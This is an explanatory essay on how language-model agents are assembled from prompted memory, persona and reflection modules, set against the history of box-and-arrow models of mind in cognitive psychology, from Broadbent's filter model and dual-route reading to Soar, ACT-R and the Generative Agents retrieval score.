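# Memory, personality and reasoning modules in language-model agents, and the box-and-arrow models of mind behind them

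## What it means to add a module to a language model by prompting

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model to decide what to do next. Some agents write software or answer customers, while others play the inhabitants of a simulated town or stand in for participants in a psychology experiment. Their designers often describe them as having a memory, a personality, a capacity to reflect and a planner, and draw them as diagrams in which boxes with these names pass information to one another. The diagrams resemble the ones psychologists have used to describe the human mind since the 1950s. However, most of the boxes are just text containing a question, which the program sends to the language model before copying the answer into a later question.

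### A single call

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. For example, "I went to the" might continue with "market" or "beach" (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word, about four characters on average). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In symbols, the model defines p(y | x), the probability of a continuation y given a text x. The text x is the prompt, and one round of sending a prompt and receiving a continuation is a call. Because the software draws at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, add that small changes in wording can also change the answer a lot.

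Everything that shapes a language model's answer comes from either its weights or its prompt. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they carry grammar, general knowledge and a great deal about how people behave. The model retains nothing of a call after it ends, so every call "begins from scratch", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry information from one conversation to another, but according to *PromptPET* (2026) they keep it in a separate store, commonly called memory. Coding agents work similarly. *Memorix* (2026) describes files of project rules that the surrounding program inserts whole into the model's input before the agent starts work. Even within one conversation, the model can use an earlier remark only if the prompt includes it again. The model itself contributes no persistence. Perrier and Bennett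 conclude that any appearance of it depends on how someone selects, summarises and appends the earlier text.

The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take in one call. In 2023, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues wrote in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* that a list of every event in an agent's life would not fit. This is less of a problem with larger windows. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, or roughly 2,500 pages at its rate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. There are still other reasons to select what goes into the prompt. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) warn in *Generative Agents* that a complete record can distract the model, and long prompts cost money. In March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted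 that OpenAI charged a higher rate for GPT-5.4 prompts over 272,000 tokens, and Google did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts over 200,000.

### Alice, an apple and a banana

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain their account of human decisions with a woman called Alice who is looking at two pieces of fruit. The agent below adapts their example. It starts without any modules, as a scene and a question:

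```
Alice is in her kitchen. On the table are an apple and a banana.
Question: What does Alice do next?
Answer: Alice
```

The model continues from the last word. "Eats the apple" and "peels the banana" are both likely continuations, since nothing in the prompt favours either. "Eats the table" is very unlikely, even though the prompt doesn't say that tables are inedible. Leibo and colleagues similarly note that the prompt would probably have to state explicitly that a particular plate is edible before the model had Alice eat it. So the bare prompt already produces sensible behaviour, but not the behaviour of any particular person.

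A persona is a text describing who the agent is, which the program includes in its prompts. Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph for each of the 25 characters in their simulated town, covering the character's occupation and relationships; John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy and loves to help people. Alice can make do with less:

```
Alice is a retired nurse. She is considerate and reliable.
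Alice is in her kitchen. On the table are an apple and a banana.
Question: What does Alice do next?
Answer: Alice
```

The designer wrote the new line and the code pastes it in. It may change the answer very little, because consideration for others has no obvious bearing on a choice between two pieces of fruit. That changes once the agent has a past. Suppose the program keeps a list of several hundred sentences about Alice in a file outside the model, and copies three of them into the prompt:

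```
Alice is a retired nurse. She is considerate and reliable.
Alice is in her kitchen. On the table are an apple and a banana.
Alice remembers:
- She has had nothing since breakfast.
- She prefers apples to bananas.
- Ten minutes ago Bob asked her to leave the apple for him.
Question: What does Alice do next?
Answer: Alice
```

With only the first two memories, the apple is the likely choice. With the third, Leibo and colleagues expect the answer to switch to the banana, and the persona becomes relevant to the choice. They also consider a stored sentence that forbids eating apples. They expect it to reduce the chance of choosing the apple more than a friend's request would, and to come up in many more situations.

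Choosing which stored sentences to paste into the next prompt is called retrieval. A common method gives every sentence an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, treated as arrows **a** and **b**, is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The code embeds the current scene, compares it with every stored sentence and takes the three that score highest.

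Bob's request mentions the apple, so it should score well. The sentence "Bob always comes round hungry at four" shares less with the scene and might not be selected. If it isn't, it won't influence this decision, even if it should.

The last addition is a call that takes place before the decision. The program sends the persona, the scene and the three memories with a different question at the end, "What kind of situation is this?" Suppose the model answers that Alice is hungry but a friend is counting on her to keep the apple. The code copies that sentence into the decision prompt:

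```
Alice is a retired nurse. She is considerate and reliable.
Alice is in her kitchen. On the table are an apple and a banana.
Alice remembers:
- She has had nothing since breakfast.
- She prefers apples to bananas.
- Ten minutes ago Bob asked her to leave the apple for him.
The situation: Alice is hungry, but a friend is counting on her
to keep the apple.
Question: What does Alice do next?
Answer: Alice
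```

The question about the situation comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who proposed that people act as if they ask themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. A designer could just as well have chosen a different question. Leibo and colleagues try "How long until Alice's next meal?" If the answer is that a feast begins in an hour, Alice becomes more likely to leave both fruits alone.

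The whole agent fits into four lines of outline code, in which "model" stands for one call:

```
facts     = the 3 stored sentences most similar to the scene
situation = model(persona + scene + facts + "What kind of situation is this?")
action    = model(persona + scene + facts + situation + "What does Alice do next?")
add the scene and the action to the store
```

Sumers and colleagues break each call a module makes to the language model into the same steps. Code fills a template with the current values, the model continues the text, and code converts the continuation into something the program can use. The final prompt therefore combines the template's fixed text with the values inserted into it.

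| Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Persona, questions and labels | The designer wrote them; code inserts them |
| Scene | The simulation supplies it |
| Memories | Code selects them; the designer or earlier calls produced the wording |
| Situation | The model, in the preceding call |
| What Alice does | The model, in the final call |

The memory of Bob's request gives the model information that the general knowledge in its weights could not have supplied. The sentence about the situation adds hardly anything that was not already in the prompt. It can still alter the decision, because the model's next words depend on all the text before them, and a stated consideration may count for more than an implicit one. Sumers and colleagues describe such preliminary calls as a way to bring one aspect of a problem to the foreground.

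### Modules and boxes

A module is a named part of an agent with its own job, inputs and outputs. It usually combines one or more prompts with ordinary code, in varying proportions. Alice's personality is a fixed text, her memory is a file with a search procedure, and her grasp of the situation comes from a call to the language model. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest a hunger module that needs no call. Its code would work out how many calories the agent has eaten, and how recently, and pass on the result as a sentence.

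At the other extreme, a module can be little more than a single question. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) uses agents to re-run experiments on trust and cooperation. The agents' emotion module prompts the model with "How are you feeling emotionally about the current situation?", and their strategy module prompts it for the best way to maximise long-term earnings. A self-reflection module in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model with "What kind of person am I?" and passes the answer to the modules that follow.

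A little notation makes the common structure plain. Let f be the code that arranges a module's inputs and its question into a prompt. The module's output is then a draw

z ~ p(· | f(inputs)),

and the agent's action is a draw

a ~ p(· | g(z₁, …, zₙ)),

where g is the code that assembles the outputs of all the modules into the decision prompt. The two formulas have the same form. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues say as much of their own agents: an output counts as an action only because the simulated environment treats it as one. Judging a situation and deciding what to do about it are, for Alice, the same operation with a different question at the end.

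A psychologist could nonetheless draw Alice as a box-and-arrow model, a diagram that explains a mental ability by dividing it into processes or stores (the boxes) and the information passed between them (the arrows). An arrow would lead from the kitchen to a box marked Perception, and another from Perception to Memory. Perception, Memory and Personality would each send an arrow to Appraisal, where Alice works out what kind of situation she is in. All four boxes would send arrows to Decision, which would send one arrow out to the kitchen and another back to Memory. Cross and colleagues explicitly liken their agents to such diagrams.

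A psychologist who draws Appraisal and Decision as separate boxes usually means that two distinguishable things happen inside a person. In the agent, both boxes are the same network called twice, the arrows are instructions to copy text, and Personality is two short sentences. The names may still be right, because something can do the job of a memory without working as human memory does. Leibo and colleagues offer their chain of questions as a description of how a person organises and transforms information, and they expressly deny that people literally talk to themselves this way.

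The question is whether a prompt labelled "memory" or "personality" does what psychologists mean by that word. A memory module should at least store what happened and retrieve it when it is relevant, and a model of human memory should presumably also forget and distort as people do. The personality label is harder to justify. Cross and colleagues describe their persona module as a source of stable differences between individuals, which is a claim about many decisions, so one decision about an apple cannot test it. If Alice is considerate, this should also show in how she treats a stranger's umbrella next week, in a prompt that mentions neither Bob nor apples.

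The most direct test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. If the designer disables Alice's store and repeats the decision, she will probably eat the apple more often. That would show that the retrieved text affected her choice, but not that it worked as a memory, since the designer could have produced much the same effect by writing "The apple on the table is Bob's" into the persona.

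What the experimenter measures also matters. Believability is how convincing human judges find an agent's behaviour as that of its character. Park and colleagues chose this measure, and they compare their agents to animated Disney characters, which seem alive but have no real agency. Fidelity is how closely an agent's behaviour matches that of real people in the same situation. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues distinguish fidelity to a social group from fidelity to a specific person, and in 2023 they listed validating the latter as an unsolved problem. An agent can be believable but have low fidelity. For example, an Alice who always leaves the apple for Bob is convincing as a considerate nurse, but she is a poor model of real retired nurses if a third of them would have eaten it.

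Several kinds of study therefore bear on the question. In some, researchers remove modules and ask people to judge the result. In others, they give agents psychology experiments already run on groups of people, or compare each agent with the recorded answers and actions of the person it represents. Researchers also test whether a personality trait described in a prompt appears in an agent's conduct as well as in its questionnaire answers. A large engineering literature covers whether memory and reasoning modules help agents complete tasks, but it is less directly relevant. Never losing a sentence may make a memory store an excellent tool, but it also makes the store a bad model of human memory.

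## Box-and-arrow models in psychology

Psychologists began drawing the mind as boxes and arrows in the 1950s, and those who studied hearing took much of the idea from telephone engineers. Engineers treat a telephone line as a channel of limited capacity, which can carry only so much information in a given time. Donald Broadbent, of the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, illustrated this with Morse code in *Perception and Communication* (1958). A single buzzer cannot sound a dot and a dash at once, so it has to sound them one after the other. Broadbent thought that a person listening to two voices faces a similar limit. According to the encyclopedia entry *Broadbent, Donald Eric*, his book may contain the first flow chart of a cognitive model.

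### Attention and memory

In that chart, information from the senses enters a short-term store, which can accept several streams at once. A filter selects one stream by a physical feature, such as its pitch or the ear it arrived at, and passes it to a channel of limited capacity. The channel's output can lead to a response, and it also updates a long-term record of which events tend to follow which. Another arrow, from the channel back to the short-term store, represents rehearsal, which can preserve information indefinitely but uses some of the channel's capacity.

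The evidence for separating the store from the channel came from an experiment with headphones. Listeners heard the digits 7, 2, 3 in one ear and, at the same moments, 9, 4, 5 in the other, and Broadbent asked them to report all six in any order. Those who succeeded almost always reported one ear before the other, giving 723945 or 945723. Nobody alternated between the ears to give 792435. When he told them to alternate, they could hardly do it at two digits per second in each ear, still found it very difficult at one per second, and could do it at one every two seconds. He estimated that hearing a digit in each ear and moving the filter across and back takes between one and two seconds, at least in the British naval ratings he tested.

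People can say only one digit at a time, but that doesn't explain why they grouped their answers by ear. Broadbent concluded that the change from taking in streams together to handling them one at a time happens further back in the nervous system than the muscles of the mouth. It doesn't happen in the ears either, since he found the same grouping when he showed people one list and played them the other. The second list has to wait while the first goes through, so the chart needs a store in front of the filter.

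Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968), in *Human Memory*, focused on the stores and drew three of them. The sensory register holds an almost photographic image of what a person just saw for several hundred milliseconds. The short-term store receives whatever the person selects from that image and loses it within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it. The long-term store is relatively permanent. The arrows stand for copying, so information that reaches the next store also stays in the previous one and fades at that store's usual rate. The arrow from the sensory register straight to the long-term store is dashed because they did not know whether such copying occurs. They called the strategies a person chooses, such as rehearsal, control processes. They compared the stores to a computer's hardware and the control processes to the programs that someone writes for it.

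Atkinson and Shiffrin used an experiment published by Peterson and Peterson in 1959 to estimate how fast the short-term store empties. People heard three consonants and then a number, and counted backwards from the number in threes so that they could not rehearse the consonants. After 3 seconds they recalled the consonants almost perfectly. By 15 to 18 seconds the probability of a correct answer had fallen to about 0.08, where it levelled off. Atkinson and Shiffrin attributed the steep fall to the short-term store emptying and the remaining 0.08 to a weak copy in the long-term store. In a related experiment by Hellyer, people who had repeated the consonants more often before counting levelled off at a higher probability, as expected if repetition strengthens the long-term copy.

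But a single memory that fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards could produce a similar curve. Atkinson and Shiffrin thought the most convincing evidence for two stores came from the psychologist Brenda Milner's patients, who had lost tissue in and around the hippocampus on both sides of the brain during surgery. The patients could still repeat a string of digits and hold on to verbal material for minutes by rehearsing it. They remembered most of their lives before the operation but could form almost no new lasting memories. There were only a few such patients, and their brains had not been healthy before the surgery. Doctors therefore tested people with damage on one side only, using an injection that temporarily disabled one half of the brain. Memory almost always failed when the injection disabled the healthy side and survived when it disabled the damaged side.

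Atkinson and Shiffrin also called the short-term store a working memory, where a person holds information while thinking. Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, saw a problem for this view in a patient whom Shallice and Warrington had studied. He could repeat only two digits. If people think with their short-term store, his learning and comprehension should have been seriously impaired, but they showed no general impairment.

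They therefore tried to reproduce his condition in healthy students by filling the store with digits and testing whether the students could still reason. Each of 12 undergraduates judged whether 32 sentences correctly described the order of two letters. For example, "A is not preceded by B" is true of the pair AB. The students took an average of 2.79 seconds per sentence in silence, 3.13 seconds while repeating "the", and 3.22 seconds while repeatedly counting from one to six. When they had to keep repeating six random digits, they took 4.27 seconds, about 50% longer than in silence, and the delay was greater for harder sentences. They still judged about nine out of ten sentences correctly.

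Remembering six digits, which is close to most people's limit, slowed the students' reasoning more than counting did, which suggests that the store that holds digits plays some part in reasoning. But if that store were also the space in which people reason, the students should have almost stopped. Baddeley and Hitch therefore divided working memory into two parts. A phonemic buffer holds a few speech sounds in order. A central executive handles reasoning, loads the buffer and reads from it, and uses some of its own capacity when the buffer overflows. On this account, Shallice and Warrington's patient had lost the buffer but kept the executive.

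*The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes how the diagram gained a box for visual and spatial information and, in 2000, another for combining information from different sources. The paper also reports that early experiments gave little support to the original idea that the executive divides one capacity between storing and processing.

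### Two routes for reading aloud

Brain damage that harms one ability and spares another produces a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence for two systems, because the harmed ability may simply be the harder one, and a general loss of function would affect it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation much less plausible, and the two cases together form a double dissociation. For example, Milner's patients kept short-term memory but lost the ability to form long-term memories, while Shallice and Warrington's patient had the reverse problem.

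The most fully developed example is the model of reading aloud. People can pronounce "zuce" without having seen it before, so they cannot depend entirely on remembered words. But they also pronounce "steak" correctly, although the usual spelling rules would give "steek". In 1973 two pairs of researchers (Forster and Chambers, and Marshall and Newcombe) proposed that readers get from print to speech in two ways. The lexical route finds the whole word's pronunciation in a mental dictionary. The nonlexical route divides the word into graphemes, which are letters or groups of letters that stand for one sound (*thigh* has two, *th* and *igh*), and converts each to a sound by rule. In the diagram, arrows lead from a box for letters to the dictionary and to the rules, and from both to a box for speech sounds.

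It follows what each route should be able to do if the other stops working:

| | Lexical route alone | Nonlexical route alone |
|---|---|---|
| Regular word (*steam*) | Correct | Correct |
| Irregular word (*steak*) | Correct | "steek" |
| Invented word (*zuce*) | Wrong | Correct |

In 1986 McCarthy and Warrington described a patient, K.T., who read regular and invented words almost normally but read only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rare ones correctly. This condition is called surface dyslexia. In *Surface dyslexia*, Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues give typical errors from two other patients, such as reading *broad* as "brode". One patient also took *route* to mean part of a tree, as would be expected of someone who sounds a word out first and then works out its meaning from the sound.

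In 1979, Beauvois and colleagues described a patient who fits the left-hand column, as *Is Developmental Dyslexia Due to a Visual and Not a Phonological Impairment?* recounts. He recognised real words as wholes but did very badly with invented ones, a pattern known as phonological dyslexia. He could name the letters in an invented word, tell whether two such words looked the same, and repeat what people said to him, so neither his eyesight nor his speech was to blame.

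Supporters of the dual-route model concluded that K.T.'s injury had damaged the lexical route and the other patient's had damaged the nonlexical one. This inference assumes that damage removes part of the system without reorganising the rest, and that both patients had previously read in the same way as everyone else. The second assumption matters more because K.T.'s condition, surface dyslexia, is rare. Among the people studied in *Common predictors of spoken and written language performance*, 59% had the phonological pattern, 34% could read hardly any words, and none had surface dyslexia.

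Temporary disruption avoids part of this problem because the brain has no time to reorganise. In *White matter disconnectivity fingerprints causally linked to dissociated forms of alexia*, researchers briefly inactivated nerve connections and found that different reading problems went with different connections. However, a further comparison did not show the link between one of these connections and trouble reading invented words.

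### Whether the boxes explain anything

One complaint about such diagrams is that a box may only rename the ability it should explain. Broadbent raised this complaint about his own work, asking what anyone gains by restating in stilted language that attention is limited and noise distracts. He answered that the everyday version is too vague to be right or wrong. "Noise distracts" suggests that people do mental arithmetic and sort cards worse in a noisy room, and experiments had shown that they do not. His own principles imply that continuous noise causes brief lapses, mostly towards the end of a long spell of work. The central executive is harder to defend in this way. Hitch and colleagues concede that it was open to the criticism of being a label for a little person inside the head, but defend it for drawing researchers to a subject they had neglected.

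The same diagram can also be compatible with contradictory predictions. Psychologists often described the two reading routes as a race in which the first to finish decides the pronunciation. If so, the route that applies spelling rules should sometimes finish first with a word like *steak*, and healthy people should sometimes say "steek". In experiments, they nearly always pronounce it correctly but take longer than they do with a regular word. Jonathan Baron had suggested a better comparison in 1977 that fits the same diagram, in which the routes are two hoses filling one bucket. If both routes contribute to the same answer, a disagreement between them slows the response without necessarily causing an error.

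Max Coltheart, the best-known defender of the dual-route model, met this objection by turning the diagram into a computer program. In the version his group published in 2001, activation builds up in small steps and both routes feed the same set of speech sounds. The lexical route starts first, and the rule route begins with the first letter on the tenth step and adds another every 17 steps. The program answers when the most active sounds reach a fixed level of activation.

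These details lead to predictions that the boxes alone could not provide. Because the rules work from left to right, an irregularity at the start of a word should cause more delay than one near the end, which the rules reach only when the lexical route has almost finished. Human readers are indeed delayed more by *chef* than by *shoe*, and more by *shoe* than by *crow*. Slowing the program's access to its dictionary produces errors like K.T.'s, and slowing the rules produces the opposite disorder. However, Coltheart's group had to balance the strengths of the two routes carefully to get these results. The program could read only one-syllable words, did not represent their meanings, and accounted for disappointingly little of the variation in how long people take to read individual words.

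### Dissociations in networks without a dictionary or rules

Connectionist networks, made of simple units whose connections change during training on examples, offered a different explanation of the patients' symptoms. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained one to turn spelling into sound without giving it a dictionary or a list of rules. They argued that a single set of connections could learn to pronounce regular, irregular and invented words. But the network pronounced only 68% of a set of invented words correctly. Coltheart's group replied with a program that extracted explicit rules from the same training words and scored 98%.

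Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Patterson built a better network in 1996. It read all of its nearly 3,000 training words and read invented ones almost as well as people do, although it still failed on some with endings that appeared nowhere in its training, such as *jinje*. They then tried to give it surface dyslexia by deleting connections, but they could not reproduce K.T.'s case. Any damage that reduced its reading of rare irregular words to K.T.'s level also ruined its reading of invented words, which K.T. read perfectly.

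Their next attempt changed how the network learned. During training they supplied extra input to the speech sounds, standing for the help that a reader gets from knowing what a word means. With this help available, the direct connections from spelling to sound never fully learned the irregular words. The longer the training lasted, the more they left those words to meaning. When the researchers took the extra input away, the results came close to K.T.'s and to those of a milder case, M.P.:

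| Correct readings of irregular words | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient M.P. | 93% | 73% |
| Network after 400 rounds of training | Almost all | About 70% |
| Patient K.T. | 47% | 26% |
| Network after 2,000 rounds of training | About 55% | About 30% |

In 2001 Harm and Seidenberg produced the opposite disorder in a related network by adding random noise to the units for speech sounds. This impaired the network's reading of invented words more than its reading of real ones. Damage to meaning and damage to speech sounds therefore produced opposite patterns of impairment in networks that had neither a dictionary nor rules.

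Coltheart answered that these networks are dual-route models too. They have one path from print to speech through meaning and one that bypasses it, and Seidenberg and McClelland had described their own design in those terms. He also pointed to patients whose reading the networks seem unable to explain. These patients have lost much of their knowledge of what words mean but still read irregular words normally. Plaut and colleagues had to suppose that they had never relied on meaning to read aloud.

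*On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* presents a similar difficulty for the explanation that impaired processing of speech sounds causes phonological dyslexia. Two patients, M.M.G. and H.B., were equally bad at tasks such as picking out the first sound of a spoken invented word. M.M.G. also had trouble reading invented words, as one would expect from this explanation, but H.B. read them with normal speed and accuracy.

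The double dissociation is therefore good evidence that there is more than one path from print to speech, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of how each path works. The direct path in Plaut's network reads invented words and many irregular ones, so "rules" is a poor name for it. Patterson and Behrmann found little consensus on what surface dyslexia implies about normal reading. The mechanism behind reading invented words is still disputed, according to *Impact of cerebellar stroke on established and emergent reading skills*.

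In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver offered an explanation for why such disputes are hard to settle with behaviour alone. They argued that a box-and-arrow diagram is a sketch of a mechanism. It describes what the parts do but omits much of their structure, and it becomes a full explanation only when someone identifies the structures that do each job. On their view, a model that predicts behaviour perfectly is still wrong if nothing in the brain does what its boxes are supposed to do.

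Hitch and colleagues also regard their model as deliberately incomplete. They compare its boxes to continents on a map, which are useful to distinguish even before the coastlines are surveyed. Broadbent wanted his terms to allow for physiology without depending on it, so that a mistake about nerve cells would not discredit a good psychological theory. He still looked for a physical basis for his filter. A click normally produces electrical activity in a cat's cochlear nucleus, an early relay between the ear and the brain, but this disappears if the cat sees a mouse just beforehand. Broadbent thought this might be the filter at work, but he noticed that his chart put a short-term store in front of the filter, and there was probably no room for one so close to the ear.

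### Newell's complaint

In the early 1970s, Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on the papers at a symposium on visual information processing. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) praised nearly all of them but doubted that together they would ever produce a science of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, most with their own small literature, and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people have one memory or two. He expected thirty more years of the same work to make both lists longer and resolve very little.

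One of Newell's examples was Broadbent's experiment with two ears, which hundreds of papers had followed. In 1972 Wingfield and Byrnes proposed in *Science* that the results had nothing to do with switching between channels. They suggested that digits fade with time, and that the order in which people report them determines how long each one has to last. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their paper would not settle the question either. Broadbent himself later supported the view that his 1958 framework needed replacing, though with another simplified one (Broadbent, 1984, *This Week's Citation Classic*).

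Newell attributed the problem to people doing the same task in different ways. Averaging over their methods may produce a pattern that no individual shows. For example, if ten people each learn a word all at once, but on different trials, their average score rises smoothly and looks like gradual learning. Psychologists could also always explain an old result by proposing that the participants had used a method no one had thought of yet.

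To limit the possibilities, a theory has to include what Newell called a control structure. A programming language has a set of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, and fixed conventions that determine which operation runs next, depending on the data. Flow diagrams in psychology usually gave only the operations. Newell otherwise admired Atkinson and Shiffrin's work, but he criticized it on this point because they had a precise model of the memory stores and yet put together a separate set of control processes for each experiment. He also remarked that the flow diagrams in the symposium papers could not carry out the tasks they described.

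Newell proposed that psychologists write programs that perform a whole experimental task, or that many of them study a single complex activity, such as chess, until they understood all of it. His most ambitious suggestion was to build one program that could read the instructions for many different experiments and do them all. He suggested production systems as a candidate for its control structure. These consist of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Much of his later work went into building such a program. He presented the result, Soar, as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until his death in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

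### Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, runnable programs that specify the memory systems and processing cycle of a mind in general and leave researchers to add the knowledge for each task. Laird (2022) compares the two in detail in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. Researchers use ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar mainly to build capable artificial agents, but the two have much the same layout.

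Working memory is at the centre and holds the current situation and the agent's goals. It includes buffers, small areas through which it exchanges information with the other modules. Perception writes to working memory. Declarative memory contains facts and experiences, procedural memory contains rules for how to act, and a motor module carries out movements. On each cycle, procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects one action. That action changes working memory, which can trigger a retrieval from declarative memory, a movement or another action. In models of human behaviour, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

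Suppose the task is to type the answer to 3 + 4. Perception places the two numbers in working memory, where they match a rule that applies when the goal is to add and there is no answer yet. The rule requests a fact about 3 and 4, and declarative memory returns "3 + 4 = 7". Working memory now satisfies the conditions of a different rule, which makes the motor module press the 7 key. The contents of working memory at each moment determined the order of these steps, with no master plan listing them. This is the control structure that Newell had found missing.

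The architectures differ most in how they limit working memory. In ACT-R, working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small bundle of facts called a chunk. A newly retrieved chunk overwrites the request that produced it, so a model has to keep sending intermediate results to declarative memory and fetching them back. Soar does not limit the size of working memory. Laird considers this convenient for building complex agents but less suited to reproducing the errors and delays of human short-term memory.

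ACT-R selects one rule at a time, based on how well it matches and how useful it has been. Soar selects an operator, a larger unit made of several rules that propose an action, compare it with others and carry it out. When the rules fail to settle on an operator, Soar creates a substate in working memory that describes the impasse and treats it as a separate problem to solve. Soar agents can plan this way, using a substate to try out what would follow from each option.

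In both programs, retrieval depends partly on a memory's activation, a number calculated from how recently and how often the agent has used that memory. The agent's rules can't access this number. Laird describes a separation between an agent's knowledge and the figures the architecture keeps about it. But an agent can raise a fact's activation by rehearsing the fact, and it can notice that a retrieval was slow, much as people can tell that a name is slow to come to mind without knowing why.

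In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what such architectures share in the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract theory that draws on cognitive science, AI and neuroscience. It has the five modules above, which run independently and communicate almost entirely through working memory. Learning changes what the memories contain but never the modules or the connections between them. Unlike language-model agents that have a planner module, the Common Model has no separate modules for planning, language or thinking about one's own thoughts. Laird explains that these have to arise from long sequences of the same simple cycle.

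This answers much of Newell's complaint, because a model built in either architecture has to perform its task within a fixed set of memories and a fixed cycle. Modellers still have considerable freedom. They usually write the rules for each experiment themselves, whereas Newell wanted a system that would work from the experiment's instructions. Many ACT-R models also add buffers for a particular task, and one language-processing model has several for intermediate results. The developers of the two architectures also haven't agreed on the basic unit of procedural memory, which is a single rule in ACT-R and a collection of rules in Soar.

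## Generative Agents: memory, reflection and planning as a sequence of prompts

Anyone who builds an agent in Soar or ACT-R has to write its rules, and it is hard to write enough of them for a character who spends days in a town where almost anything can happen. Park and colleagues left most of that work to a language model. Their town, Smallville, resembles the computer game The Sims and has houses, shops, a college, a café and a bar. Its 25 inhabitants get their behaviour from gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. A program around the model has modules for memory, reflection and planning, which all use the same time-stamped list of English sentences, called the memory stream.

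### From persona to first memories

Each character begins as a paragraph of description, which the program splits at the semicolons. It enters each piece into the memory stream as a separate memory. John Lin, the pharmacist, starts with ten memories. One records that he lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. Another records that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. When the program later retrieves memories for John, it selects from both these initial entries and the records of everything that has happened to him since.

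Most prompts need a short description of the agent, so the program writes a new one at regular intervals. It separately retrieves memories about the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about how life is going, and the model summarises each batch. Code joins the three summaries to the agent's name, age and a few traits, which for Eddy are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". The rest of what the prompts contain about Eddy's character is the model's summary of the retrieved memories, so it can change as his memories accumulate.

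The characters in Generative Agents are invented. In 2024, Park and others built agents from interviews with real people, which allows a stricter test because researchers can compare the agents with those people.

### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Each entry in the stream contains a sentence, the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it. The simplest entries are observations. At every step of the simulation, a server sends each agent a description of the people and objects within a set distance. *Architecting Generative Agents*, a Stanford lecture (Park, 2024), shows a few seconds of observations from the café worker Isabella Rodriguez: Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty, and Giorgio is playing the piano. The entry about Giorgio appears three times with the same time stamp. The stream therefore fills quickly, mostly with unimportant observations.

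When Park and colleagues summarised all of Isabella's memories and asked what she was passionate about, she talked blandly about collaborations and keeping the café clean. When they selected relevant memories instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. The program selects memories by giving each one a score with three parts.

The first part, recency, is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Each retrieval resets h to zero, however old the memory is, so a memory that is retrieved often keeps a high recency score and is more likely to be retrieved again.

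The program prompts the model to rate each memory's importance from 1 to 10, where 1 is mundane, such as brushing one's teeth, and 10 is extremely poignant, such as a break-up. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. It makes this rating when the program stores the memory, and *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a score that changes with use, points out that the original rating is static. For example, an empty refrigerator might be rated 2 on an ordinary day, and the memory would keep that rating even if Isabella later needed to feed a party.

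Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and a query, usually a sentence about the present situation. Relevance can partly make up for an outdated importance rating, since a query about party food should be fairly similar to a memory about a refrigerator.

The three parts have different ranges, so the program rescales each one across all the memories it is comparing. If x is a memory's value for one part, the rescaled value is

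(x − min) / (max − min),

which is 0 for the lowest memory and 1 for the highest. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance.

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program ranks the memories by score and includes as many of the top ones as fit in the prompt.

Suppose that a friend asks Maria about Valentine's Day, and that she has only three memories, none of which the program has retrieved since storing it. In this invented example, each arrow leads from the original value to the rescaled one:

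| Memory | Hours ago | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying her room | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.2 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Discussing decorations | 10 | 0.951 → 0.79 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.5 → 0.50 | 1.79 |
| Asking Klaus out | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.8 → 1.00 | 2.00 |

The oldest memory ranks first, although it scores zero for recency. This seems right, since a person would probably mention asking Klaus out.

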